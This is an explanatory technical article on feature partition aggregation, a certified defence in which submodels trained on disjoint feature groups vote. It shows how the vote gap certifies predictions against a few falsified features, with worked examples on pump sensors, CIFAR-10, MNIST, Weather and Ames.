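# Splitting input features among voting submodels as a certified defence against sparse attacks

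## The defence in outline, and the terms needed to judge it

A classifier assigns a label to an input, and an attacker who can falsify part of the input can sometimes control the label. In a sparse attack, the attacker changes only a few features, such as columns of a table row or pixels of an image, but can set them to any value. One defence divides the features into groups, trains a separate model on each group and lets these submodels vote, so changing one feature can affect only one vote.

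Suppose a water company wants to predict whether a pump is about to fail. Its table has five columns: temperature, pressure, vibration, flow, and hours since the last service. The company trains five submodels, one per column, so the temperature submodel learns only from past temperatures and the record of failures. For today's row, four submodels vote "sound" and one votes "failing". If somebody tampers with the vibration sensor, the vibration submodel may output anything, but the other four receive the same numbers as before and so give the same answers. At worst the vote moves from 4–1 to 3–2, and "sound" still wins. The company therefore has a proof that the prediction for this row survives one falsified column, but no proof for two, which could make the vote 2–3.

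A single model trained on all five columns has no such guarantee, because changing any one column may be enough to change its output. However, it can learn interactions between columns that the five submodels cannot. A high temperature may be harmless at high flow and alarming at low flow, for example, and a submodel that sees only one column cannot learn this. Larger groups let submodels learn some interactions, but not those between features in different groups. The guarantee therefore tends to reduce accuracy on honest inputs, and the size of that reduction is the main question about the defence.

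### What a certificate proves

A feature, in what follows, is one unit of input that counts as one change for the attacker: a table column, say, or a whole pixel with its three colour values. Sparse attacks also go by the name ℓ0 attacks, after the ℓ0 norm, which counts the non-zero entries of a vector. If x is the original input and x′ the altered one, ‖x − x′‖₀ is the number of features in which they differ. The size of each difference plays no part. An evasion attack alters the input of a model that has already finished training. (Attackers may also get at the training data, which is a separate worry.)

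T is the number of submodels when no two of them share a feature, and a plurality vote picks the label with the most votes. A certificate is a proof that one prediction cannot change under a stated attack. Its certified radius, r, is the number of changed features that the prediction provably survives, meaning that the label stays the same for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖₀ ≤ r. The pump row has r = 1. Another row might split the submodels 3–2 and get r = 0, which means it has no certified protection. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) introduces a version of the defence called feature partition aggregation (FPA), using a four-column example to show how a plurality vote certifies a prediction.

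A proof is useful because testing a model with attacks can make it look much more robust than it is. Levine and Feizi (2019) argue for proofs in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* because new attacks keep defeating defences that were tested against older ones. The measured accuracy also depends heavily on which attack the tester picks. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that a network hardened against sparse attacks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, kept 60.9% accuracy against one attack and 41.6% against another when the attacker could change ten pixels.

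A certificate, by contrast, can understate a defence's resistance, because it guarantees only a minimum and the true resistance may be much higher. On images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified a median of 8 changed pixels for their defence, in which one model votes over many randomly masked copies of the input. In tests, known sparse attacks had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed. The median for an attacker with no limits presumably lies between these two figures.

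### Scoring a whole test set

A radius belongs to a single prediction, so comparing defences takes some way of adding up. Here are ten invented test inputs.

| Test input | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Changes it provably survives | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
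| Radius as scored | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the model classifies correctly, which is eight out of ten, or 80%. Certified accuracy at r is the share of all ten inputs that have both a correct prediction and a certified radius of at least r. It is 70% at r = 1 (inputs A to G), 60% at r = 2, 40% at r = 3, and 10% at r = 5, where only A qualifies. Input I never counts, even though falsifying three features provably cannot change its prediction, because the prediction is wrong and the guarantee is therefore of no use to the user.

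The median certified radius is the middle value of the sorted scores. Here the scores are −∞, −∞, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and the two middle values are both 2, so the median is 2. Giving each misclassified input a score of −∞ stops a defence from looking strong by classifying only a few easy inputs correctly. Without the two errors, the median would be 2.5.

The median radius can still hide a drop in clean accuracy, which is the drawback that matters here. Suppose a retrained ensemble gets G and H wrong and performs as before on the other inputs. Clean accuracy drops from 80% to 60%, but the median radius stays the same because G and H were already below the middle. Hammoudeh and Lowd report the median together with classification accuracy, following Levine and Feizi.

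### Why count features

Much of the research on adversarial inputs limits the size of the change rather than the number of features changed. Every pixel may shift a little, so long as the total stays under some bound. This makes reasonable sense for pixels, which share one scale, but much less for a table row that holds a temperature in degrees, a floor area in square feet and a type of roof. One would have to decide how many degrees equal a square foot, and the distance between two types of roof has no obvious meaning. Counting altered columns avoids both problems.

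It also fits how a break-in may happen. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a sensor network in which a different sensor supplies each column. An attacker who takes over one sensor has no reason to keep the changes small and can report any value in every row, including rows that later serve as training data. The limit on such an attacker is the number of sensors they control, which is what r counts.

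The one-pixel attack was the early demonstration for images. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) looked for a single position and colour that would change a network's label. Their search keeps 400 candidate changes and recombines them to make 400 new ones. Each new candidate replaces its parent if it does better, and the process repeats up to 100 times. The search needs the network's output probabilities but no knowledge of its inner workings.

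Changing one pixel was enough to make the network misclassify between 22.6% and 35.2% of ordinary 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network. The rate was 16% on larger photographs from ImageNet. The paper's headline figure of 68% comes from a less restricted attack on Kaggle's version of the CIFAR-10 test set, which includes rotated, blurred and noisy pictures. Su and colleagues describe their attack as the opposite of the usual one, because it changes a few pixels by any amount, while others changed every pixel by a limited amount.

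In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) selected 32 studies from 2017 to early 2026 and complained that the field relies too much on toy benchmarks. The weakness is therefore well documented, at least on small images, but it is harder to say how often anyone exploits it outside a laboratory.

### Where the idea came from

The practice of giving each model only some of the features predates the concern about attacks. Ho (1998), in *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*, built forests of 100 decision trees, gave each tree a random half of the features and combined their answers by vote. On four public datasets, the forests classified unseen data better than a single tree trained on all the features. Ho's aim was accuracy, but the paper notes that a tree's answer stays the same when only features outside its selection change,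 and the later proofs rest on that property. It would have given Ho's own forests little protection, because each feature went to about 50 of the 100 trees, and one falsified feature could in the worst case have changed all 50 votes.

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, credit Biggio and colleagues with applying Ho's method in adversarial settings in 2010. Biggio and colleagues tested spam filters with simulated attacks but offered no proofs. Calzavara and colleagues made the feature groups disjoint. If the attacker can change at most b features, and one tree is trained on each of 2b + 1 groups, then a majority of the trees, at least b + 1, are unaffected.

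Even when an attack leaves most of the trees untouched, the majority vote can still be wrong. If two falsified features affect two of five trees, and one of the other three was already wrong, the attacker can win 3–2. Certifying a prediction therefore requires counting the actual votes for each class on that input.

The defence's other source is work on defending against attacks on training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training examples into parts and leaves their features whole. A hash function turns each example into a number that determines its part; for images, this number is based on the sum of the pixel values. Each part trains one submodel, and the submodels take a plurality vote. Because an example's part depends only on its own content, inserting a new example does not move the others, so the insertion affects only one submodel and its vote.

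Levine and Feizi used this scheme to certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted or deleted training images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and against nine on CIFAR-10. The scheme does not defend against evasion, because every submodel receives the whole test input, including any falsified pixel.

FPA, which appeared at a workshop in 2023 and at the AAAI conference in 2024, applies the same scheme to features. Hammoudeh and Lowd call it the transpose of deep partition aggregation. In a matrix of training data with one row per example and one column per feature, the older method divides the rows and FPA divides the columns. The vote arithmetic is nearly the same in both, so later improvements to one method can often be applied to the other.

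Research continues on both the older and the newer branch. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) treats Ho's random subspaces as the basis of current certified defences against ℓ0 changes, and aims to explain which features such an ensemble relies on. For attacks that flip training labels, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) found that a certificate that also uses information from inside the submodels can give stronger guarantees with notably few submodels. Using few submodels would also help when features are split among them, because each extra submodel leaves fewer features for the others, but the result concerns labels and does not automatically apply to features.

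### The four datasets behind the FPA results

Most of the measurements of FPA come from four datasets, two of images and two of tables.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Features | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | which of 10 kinds of object a photograph shows | 1,024 pixels | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| MNIST | which of 10 digits somebody wrote | 784 pixels | 60,000 | 10,000 |
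| Weather | ground temperature, correct within 3°C | 128 columns | 3,012,917 | 531,720 |
| Ames | sale price of a house, correct within 15% | 352 columns | 2,637 | 293 |

Hammoudeh and Lowd classified the images with small neural networks that train quickly. For the tables they used gradient-boosted decision trees, which sum the predictions of many small trees and generally do very well on tabular data.

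Weather and Ames require numerical predictions, not the labels used in a vote. The ensemble therefore outputs the median of the submodels' predictions, and the certificate depends on whether an attacker can push that median out of the permitted band. Suppose the true temperature is 12°C, any prediction from 9 to 15 counts as correct, and five submodels predict 10, 11, 13, 14 and 19. The median is 13. Four of the five predictions are at or below the upper limit, a majority that survives one changed vote, while all five are above the lower limit, which survives two. The attacker will choose the easier side, so r = 1. "Accuracy" on these two datasets always means the share of predictions inside the band. For a house at the average Ames test price of $184,000, the band extends about $27,600 either way.

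The datasets' limits apply to every result measured on them. The Ames test set is so small that one percentage point is about three houses. The two image datasets contain tiny pictures. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test on full ImageNet, and they note that existing certified defences against training-data attacks also avoid it because of the computation that training requires. The two tabular datasets, Weather and Ames, do not come from networks that anyone attacked. Hammoudeh and Lowd chose them as stand-ins for data in which several parties supply different columns.

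## Deciding what counts as a feature and dividing the features into groups

The certified radius is a number of features, so its meaning depends on what the designer counts as one feature. The right unit is whatever an attacker can change in one go, which in a photograph is normally a whole pixel. If the designer instead split the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image among the submodels as separate features, altering one pixel could change three votes, and a certificate for 12 features would cover only four pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd avoid this by treating each pixel as one feature.

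### How the wrong unit overstates the radius

Suppose the water company adds two columns to its pump table, both computed from the vibration sensor: the highest reading of the past hour and the change since yesterday. The table now has seven columns, and the company trains one submodel on each. For one row, six submodels vote "sound" and only the temperature submodel votes "failing". "Sound" would still win 4–3 if two of its votes changed, but would lose 3–4 if three did. The row therefore has r = 2, and the company concludes that the prediction survives two falsified sensors.

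But an attacker who takes over the vibration sensor controls three columns and therefore three votes, which is enough to change the result, so the radius counted in sensors is 0. Putting the three vibration columns in one group fixes this. The company then has five submodels again, and if they vote 4–1, the row has r = 1, which guarantees the result against an attack on any one sensor.

Categories cause a similar problem. Many models need numbers, so designers often use one-hot encoding, which replaces a category such as the type of roof with one column for each possible type. The column for the actual type holds a 1 and the others hold a 0. Changing the type of roof changes two columns, and an attacker who can write to the encoded table directly could change every column in the encoding. The columns of one encoding therefore belong in the same group.

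In the Ames house-price data, what counts as a feature affects what a certificate covers. De Cock, in *Ames Housing Data Set*, lists 80 explanatory variables, 46 of them categorical. Hammoudeh and Lowd count 352 features in the same data, and the extra columns presumably come from one-hot encoding. Their best median certified radius on Ames is 3. Falsifying one category can change two one-hot columns. If those columns can land in different groups, a radius of 3 covers three falsified numerical entries, such as floor areas, but only one falsified category.

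An attacker may also break into a data supplier and change every column it provides. According to *Shifts* (2021), which introduced the Weather dataset, the data include predictions from three forecasting systems, one American, one Canadian and one known as WRF. Suppose one of these systems supplied 40 of the 128 columns. A random division into 21 groups would put at least one of those 40 columns into about 19 of the groups. Hammoudeh and Lowd's best median radius on Weather, 4 columns with 21 submodels, would not cover an attacker who controlled all 40.

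Grouping by supplier would solve this but leave only three submodels, whose majority can survive at most one changed vote, and only when all three agree beforehand. The number of independent sources therefore limits the number of useful groups. Columns that no attacker can reach are an exception and can go to every submodel, because an attacker can change votes only through the columns it controls. For example, the company can share the date and the location this way if it is certain of them. The certificate then depends on the company being right about those columns.

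### What a good division has to achieve

Hammoudeh and Lowd set two aims for dividing the features. One is that every group should contain enough information to predict well by itself, since each wrong vote cancels a correct one. If five of 25 submodels are excellent and the other 20 are nearly guessing among ten labels, the guesses will scatter. The right label may well win, but only by a few votes, so the certified radius will be small. Spreading the same information evenly across the groups can give a much wider margin.

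Spreading the useful features evenly among the groups helps only if there are enough of them. Calzavara and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change b features at will defeats any kind of model that has only b useful ones. Their own scheme requires more than this. Each of its 2b + 1 disjoint groups must contain something useful, because the b + 1 trees that escape the attack must all be correct, and they could be any of the trees.

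The other aim is to separate as few useful interactions between features as possible. In the extreme case, separating two features removes all the information they carry about the label. Suppose a pipe has two valves that should always be in the same position, and the label is "fault" whenever exactly one of them is open. This relation is called XOR, for "exclusive or". If all four combinations of positions are equally common, faults make up half of the rows with a given valve open and half of the rows with it closed. A submodel that receives only one of the valves can therefore do no better than chance, while a submodel that receives both can be right every time.

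No way of counting the votes can repair this. Let the first submodel cast u(0) votes for "fault" when its valve is closed and u(1) when it is open, and let the second cast v(0) and v(1), with negative numbers for votes against. The ensemble predicts "fault" when the total is above zero. XOR requires

- u(0) + v(1) > 0 and u(1) + v(0) > 0, for the two faults;
- u(0) + v(0) ≤ 0 and u(1) + v(1) ≤ 0, for the two sound states.

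Adding the inequalities for the two faults gives u(0) + u(1) + v(0) + v(1) > 0. Adding those for the two sound states gives u(0) + u(1) + v(0) + v(1) ≤ 0, a contradiction. Votes from separate groups can add up evidence, so two columns that each weakly suggest a fault may together change the result. But these votes cannot represent a case where the meaning of one column reverses with the value of another.

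Any division into many equal groups separates nearly all pairs of features, but this rarely does as much harm on real data as it does on XOR. With T equal groups, two features picked at random share a group with a probability of roughly 1/T. On CIFAR-10, 3.9% of all pixel pairs stay together with 25 submodels, and 0.8% with 115. For a given T, every equal division keeps the same number of pairs together, so the designer can choose only which pairs to keep.

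### Random, strided, patch and spiral division

Balanced random division randomly assigns the features to groups whose sizes differ by at most one. It works on any dataset and needs no knowledge of what the features mean, and Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend it as a first attempt. However, certified accuracy can depend on which random division is used. In ten trials on Weather with 11 submodels, certified accuracy at r = 4 averaged 42.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points.

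It therefore makes sense to treat the division as a setting to tune, as Hammoudeh and Lowd do, by comparing several divisions on validation data (examples set aside for tuning). They add that the validation data may contain falsified values, provided that these resemble the falsified values in the data the model will be used on.

Calzavara and colleagues' algorithm draws a random division of the features, trains a tree on each group, and tests whether the trees together do better than always predicting the more common label. If not, it discards the division and draws another. It then pools the trees from several accepted divisions, so each feature goes to one tree per division.

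For images one can do better than chance, because the position of a pixel says something about its value. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly the same colour, so a second pixel right beside the first adds little, and the most informative pixels tend to lie near the centre. Strided division deals the pixels out in turn, like cards. If d is the number of pixels, numbered row by row from 1, submodel t receives

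S_t = { j ∈ {1, …, d} : j mod T = t − 1 },

where j mod T is the remainder when T divides j. With T = 25, the first submodel receives pixels 25, 50, 75, 100 and so on. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so these four lie in columns 25, 18, 11 and 4 of the first four rows. The pattern moves seven places to the left with each row and covers the whole picture.

With T = 32, each submodel receives a single vertical line of pixels. The first receives pixels 32, 64, 96 and so on, which form the right-hand edge of the picture. Lines near the edges may contain only background. Larger multiples of the image width also give each submodel one vertical line, but with gaps. On an image w pixels wide, a submodel's pixels fall in at most w / gcd(T, w) columns, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. On CIFAR-10, any odd T allows all 32 columns, while T = 40 allows only four. The formula does not catch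 every bad case, since T = 33 also allows all 32 columns but gives each submodel a single diagonal line that wraps around at the edge. Drawing the groups before training is an easy way to check for such patterns.

Hammoudeh and Lowd left the worst values of T out of their tables of median radii, but one of them, T = 160, appears among the certified accuracies in Hammoudeh's doctoral dissertation (2023). With 160 submodels, five times the image width, each receives six or seven pixels from a single column. Under a plurality vote, certified accuracy at r = 26 was 27.8%, lower than with either 115 submodels (33.5%) or 250 (35.6%). Clean accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because at 60.9% it lay between the figures for 115 submodels (62.4%) and 250 (53.3%). The submodels on the central columns probably still won the vote, but by smaller margins.

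Patch division cuts the picture into a grid of blocks and gives each submodel one block. Hammoudeh and Lowd report, without giving figures, that it did much worse than random division. They attribute this to the high correlation between pixels within a block and to the many blocks that contain nothing from the centre, two faults that striding avoids. Patches keep more neighbouring pixels together than the other divisions do, so on these images, at least, giving every submodel a view of the whole picture seems to matter more than letting it compare adjacent pixels.

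Dividing the image into patches could still be useful against an attacker who cannot change scattered pixels but can put a five-by-five-pixel sticker somewhere on the object. Under strided division with T = 25, that sticker touches 21 of the 25 groups. If the groups were instead blocks at least six pixels wide, it could touch no more than four. Whether this would make up for the weaker submodels is an open question, because Hammoudeh and Lowd judged patches only by the number of pixels changed.

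They also tried a spiral division, which ranks the pixels by their distance from the centre, counted in steps along rows and columns, and deals them out in that order so that each submodel gets some of the central ones. Striding was consistently the best of the three regular patterns.

### How much the division matters

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared strided with random division under a plurality vote. On CIFAR-10, striding raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points with 25 submodels and by up to 5.8 with 115. On MNIST, the largest gain was 11.9 points. These are the largest gains at any radius, and the gain at a particular radius can be much smaller.

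| Dataset | T | Radius r | Certified accuracy, random (%) | Certified accuracy, strided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 1 | 72.1 | 76.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 8 | 42.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 115 | 1 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 115 | 30 | 25.1 | 29.1 |
| MNIST | 25 | 1 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| MNIST | 25 | 8 | 57.5 | 66.4 |
| MNIST | 80 | 1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| MNIST | 80 | 32 | 3.1 | 5.3 |

At r = 1, striding gains four points in one case and almost nothing in two, and it loses four points on MNIST with 80 submodels. Its advantage is mostly at larger radii, so it mainly widens voting margins where the correct class was already winning. A better division does not reliably raise clean accuracy for a given T, but it may help indirectly by letting the designer reach a required radius with fewer submodels, which usually improves clean accuracy.

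The gain shrinks at larger T because each submodel receives fewer pixels. With 115 submodels, each one receives eight or nine, which give little information about the picture whether or not they are evenly spaced.

Neither method was consistently better on tabular data. On Weather, striding did better with 11 submodels, random division did better with 21, and the two performed similarly with 31. The order of columns in a table is largely arbitrary, so assigning them to submodels in turn amounts to assigning them at random. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore used striding for their main image results and random division for their tables.

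A table could benefit from a division based on what its columns contain, for example by measuring which columns duplicate each other and which matter only in combination. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to learn such a grouping, or derive it from measures of information, for a certified vote. *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution* (2025), the nearest recent case, describes a network for tables that sorts the columns into three data types and learns one shared set of input parameters for each type. But all the columns still feed the same network, so a falsified column can affect the whole output, and the grouping provides no proof of robustness.

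### Training the submodels

Any type of model can serve as a submodel, because the certificate depends on the votes, not on how the submodels produce them. With tabular data, the columns outside a submodel's group can be deleted before training. Image networks usually expect a complete grid, so Hammoudeh and Lowd give each submodel a full-sized image in which every pixel outside its group is 0. A constant carries no information about the pixels it replaces, so the submodel depends only on its own group.

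Giving an image submodel fewer pixels does not make it faster to train, because the network processes the blank pixels too. One CIFAR-10 submodel took about 540 seconds to train on a desktop computer, whether the pixels were split among 25 submodels or 115. Boosted trees do train faster with fewer columns. A Weather submodel took 13 seconds with 11 groups and 9 seconds with 31.

For CIFAR-10 they also used data augmentation, which alters the training images at random so that the network does not memorise them. They shifted each image by up to four pixels, mirrored half of them and erased a random square of eight by eight pixels. They did this after blanking the pixels outside the group. Shifting first would have moved pixels from other groups into positions that the submodel can see. An evasion certificate would still hold, because test images are not shifted. But a pixel falsified throughout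 the training data could influence several submodels, and the guarantee against training-data attacks would fail.

Hammoudeh's dissertation compares boosted trees with linear models as submodels on the tables. A linear model multiplies each column by a weight and adds up the results. The percentages below are clean accuracies, and T = 1 means a single model that uses all the columns.

| T | Weather, boosted trees | Weather, linear | Ames, boosted trees | Ames, linear |
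|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.70 | 86.05 | 88.05 | 89.25 |
| 5 | 85.29 | 83.34 | 84.64 | 82.08 |
| 21 | 76.10 | 67.09 | 65.53 | 61.60 |

Trees did better than linear models in every divided ensemble here, even on Ames, where a single linear model beat a single tree model. With 21 submodels, trees also had a larger median radius than linear models, 4 against 2 on Weather and 3 against 2 on Ames.

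Dividing the features can do damage by separating features that interact or by leaving submodels with too little information, and the linear results also help to tell these apart. A linear model cannot use an interaction such as XOR, so it loses none when the columns are divided. Yet between T = 1 and T = 21 the linear ensembles lost about 19 points on Weather and 28 on Ames, compared with 17 and 23 for the trees. Most of the linear ensembles' loss must come from submodels with too little information, and the same is probably true of the trees. Lost interactions may matter more when there are few groups. With five submodels, the trees lost 7 points on Weather and the linear models fewer than 3, although the linear models lost more on Ames.

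## Taking a plurality vote and computing its certificate

Once the submodels have finished training, predicting a label and certifying the prediction both come down to counting votes. Number the labels from 0, and let f_t(x) be the label that submodel t chooses for the input x. The votes for label y are

c_y(x) = the number of submodels t with f_t(x) = y,

and the ensemble predicts the label with the most votes. Two labels can draw, so the designer has to settle ties in advance. Hammoudeh and Lowd give a tie to the label with the smaller number, as Levine and Feizi did when they divided training examples.

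The vote gap between two labels y and y′ is

gap(y, y′) = c_y(x) − c_y′(x) − 1[y′ < y],

where the last term is 1 if y′ has the smaller number and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the lead of y over y′, less one vote if a tie would go to y′. With that correction, y beats y′ exactly when the gap is zero or more. A label that is ahead leads by at least one vote, so its gap cannot be negative. If the two labels are level, the gap is 0 when y wins the tie and −1 when it loses.

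Let a be the winning label and b the runner-up, meaning the label that would win if a dropped out. Hammoudeh and Lowd's theorem gives the certified radius as

r = ⌊gap(a, b) / 2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

### Why the formula holds

Suppose an attacker changes any r features by any amount. Three facts together show that a still wins.

1. Each feature belongs to one group, so at most r submodels receive an altered input. All the others receive the same numbers as before and return the same labels.
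2. One changed vote reduces the gap between a and a rival y by at most two. The reduction is two if the vote moves from a to y. It is one if the vote moves from a to some third label, or from a third label to y.
3. No rival is closer to a than the runner-up is, so gap(a, y) ≥ gap(a, b) for every rival y. A rival with fewer votes than b is at least one vote further behind, which makes up for any advantage in a tie. A rival with as many votes as b must have a larger number than b, or it would be the runner-up itself, so it cannot do better than b in a tie with a.

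After the attack, the gap between a and any rival b is therefore at least gap(a, b) − 2r. Since r is at most half of gap(a, b), the remaining gap is at least zero, so a still beats every rival.

The first fact still holds if the attacker has also altered those features throughout the training data, because only one submodel trains on each feature. A sensor that reports false values both in training and in today's row counts once towards r. This holds only if the training labels, which all the submodels share, are genuine and training always produces the same submodel from the same data.

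The third fact is easy to mishandle in code. Suppose 17 submodels give label 1 seven votes and labels 0 and 2 five votes each. A program that picks label 2 as the runner-up computes a gap of 2 and reports r = 1. But moving a single vote from label 1 to label 0 makes the score 6–6, and label 0 wins the tie. The correct gap is 7 − 5 − 1 = 1, so r = 0. Levine and Feizi's version of the formula avoids this error by comparing the winner with every rival and applying the tie-break correction to each separately.

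### An example with fifteen votes

Fifteen submodels give eight votes to label 0, four to label 1 and three to label 2. Label 0 wins, label 1 is the runner-up, and a tie between them would go to label 0. The gap is 8 − 4 − 0 = 4, so r = 2. The table shows the vote counts as an attacker moves votes from label 0 to label 1, one at a time.

| Votes changed | Label 0 | Label 1 | Label 2 | Prediction |
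|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0, on the tie-break |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

An attacker who changes three features succeeds only if they lie in the right groups. If all three lie in one group, only one vote can change. If they lie in the groups of the three submodels that voted for label 2, the attacker can at best reach 8–7–0, and label 0 still wins. The radius holds for every placement of the changes, including the one that most favours the attacker.

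If the two leading labels swap numbers but keep their votes, the winner is label 1, the runner-up is label 0, and a tie goes to the runner-up. The gap falls to 8 − 4 − 1 = 3 and r falls to 1, because two changed votes produce a 6–6 tie that the original winner loses. The numbering affects r only when the lead is even, since moving votes from the winner to the runner-up never turns an odd lead into a tie.

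Under any tie-break, a lead of at least 2k + 1 votes certifies the outcome against k changes. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) give this condition in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* for votes on a language model's next word or word fragment. The lead of 4 in the example is enough for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

The radius also depends on how the losing votes are split. If the winner has eight of the fifteen votes and the other seven all go to one rival, the score is 8–7 and r = 0. If the seven go to different labels, the gap is 7, or 6 if the runner-up wins ties, and r = 3 either way. Submodels that all make the same mistake, such as taking cats for dogs, therefore reduce the radius more than submodels that make different mistakes. Votes for third-placed labels do not enter the formula, but the submodels that cast them may well rank the winner above the runner-up,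 and run-off voting uses that ranking.

### Tight in theory, pessimistic in practice

Without further knowledge of the submodels, no rule that uses only the votes can guarantee a larger radius than this formula gives, because changing one feature might let the attacker make that feature's submodel output any label. The attacker could then choose r + 1 groups whose submodels voted for a, change one feature in each, and make all of them vote for b. This would reduce the gap by 2(r + 1), taking it below zero and changing the prediction.

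Real submodels usually give the attacker less control. With 25 groups on CIFAR-10, each submodel receives about 41 pixels, and changing one of them may leave its prediction unchanged or switch it to a label that does not help the attacker. Calzavara and colleagues describe this for decision trees, which test one feature after another against a threshold. A tree may contain a feature but not test it for a given row. If it does, only a change in one direction can alter the result of that test, and the new path may still end at the same label.

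Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, call the worst-case view the unit-cost assumption, because it treats a single change as enough to control a whole submodel. They were writing about altered training examples, and argued that the assumption makes certificates understate the true robustness. Certificates that account for the submodels' internals, like the one in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, can certify some of the robustness that this assumption misses.

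The size of the difference is less clear. Calzavara and colleagues call the assumption very conservative, but found that it introduced only a small error in their experiments with trees. Ghitu and Wicker tried practical backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger in the training data, on language models. Dividing the data among voting submodels cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. This suggests that ordinary attacks gain much less from a touched submodel than the proof allows, but an attack designed to defeat the vote might do better. Neither result comes from image networks that each receive a few pixels.

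### How large the radius can get

The lead is at most T, when all the submodels agree, so r cannot exceed T/2. Levine and Feizi note the same ceiling for their scheme. If the unanimous choice is any label other than 0, the tie-break correction reduces the lead to T − 1. With 24 submodels, a unanimous vote certifies 12 changes for label 0 but only 11 for the other labels. With 25, it certifies 12 for every label, which is a small reason to prefer an odd number of submodels.

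The ceiling also sets a minimum number of groups. Certifying r features under any tie-break requires a lead of at least 2r + 1 votes, and therefore at least 2r + 1 submodels. Calzavara and colleagues' scheme also uses 2r + 1 groups.

But 2r + 1 submodels are enough only when they all agree. With Hammoudeh and Lowd's 25 submodels, a radius of 12 requires a unanimous vote, since a 24–1 vote is a lead of only 23 and gives r = 11. Their certified accuracy at r = 12 is therefore the share of test images on which all 25 submodels chose the right label.

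| Dataset | All 25 right, random division (%) | All 25 right, strided division (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.2 | 25.0 |
| MNIST | 11.3 | 20.1 |

With 115 submodels on CIFAR-10, the certified radius r cannot exceed 57 pixels. Certified accuracy at r = 50, which requires a lead of at least 100 votes, was 8.9% under strided division. Across all the ensemble sizes that Hammoudeh and Lowd tried, the best median radius under a plurality vote was 11 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 9 on MNIST.

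The expected lead is a better guide for planning than the ceiling. If the winner typically gets 60% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, the lead is 0.4T and the radius is about 0.2T. A company that wants to withstand ten falsified features would then need about 50 submodels, although the ceiling for 21 submodels is already ten. If the 60% and 20% come from a smaller ensemble, even 50 is probably too few, because each submodel would have fewer features and the lead would probably narrow.

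### Certifying a shortlist

Some systems output several labels, such as the two most likely faults in a pump. A top-k prediction consists of the k labels with the most votes, and it counts as correct if the true label is among them. For a given label y, the certificate states how many features an attacker can change without removing y from the list.

There is no short formula for this, because the attacker has to lift k rivals above y, and the best rival to help can change after every vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd compute the answer with a greedy algorithm, which makes the most damaging single change at each step:

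1. Find the label in place k + 1, the first one off the list.
2. Move one vote from y to that label.
3. Repeat until y is off the list. The radius is the number of moves minus one.

Take the fifteen votes again, with k = 2 and y = 0.

| Moves | Label 0 | Label 1 | Label 2 | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0, 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0, 1 |
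| 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2, 1 |

The fourth move pushes label 0 off the list, so its radius is 3, one more than for first place alone. Three changes can never be enough, because they would leave label 0 with at least five votes, and both rivals would need at least six to pass it. That would take at least 17 votes, and there are only 15.

Each label on the shortlist has its own radius. Label 1 is in second place with four votes, and moving one of them to label 2 makes the score 8–3–4 and removes label 1 from the shortlist. If label 1 is the true label, the shortlist is correct but has radius r = 0.

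The greedy choice is the best one for the attacker because moving a vote from y to the label just below the list narrows the difference between them by two, and no single change can do more. The order of the moves does not affect the final count. If a label has no votes and is on the list only because of the tie-break, the algorithm takes a vote from the leading label instead. For example, if all three submodels vote for label 0, the top two are labels 0 and 1, and moving one vote from label 0 to label 2 is enough to remove label 1.

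When k = 1, the procedure gives the same radius as the theorem. It uses only vote counts, so it also works for deep partition aggregation and other schemes in which each change affects only one vote.

### Certifying a number

For numerical predictions, such as those on Weather and Ames, the ensemble outputs the median of its submodels' predictions. Hammoudeh and Lowd showed that certifying this median reduces to certifying a vote between two labels. An average would be unsuitable because one false prediction could move it by any amount. For example, adding $700,000 to one of seven house-price predictions raises their average by $100,000. Changing one prediction can move the median only as far as a neighbouring prediction, however large the change.

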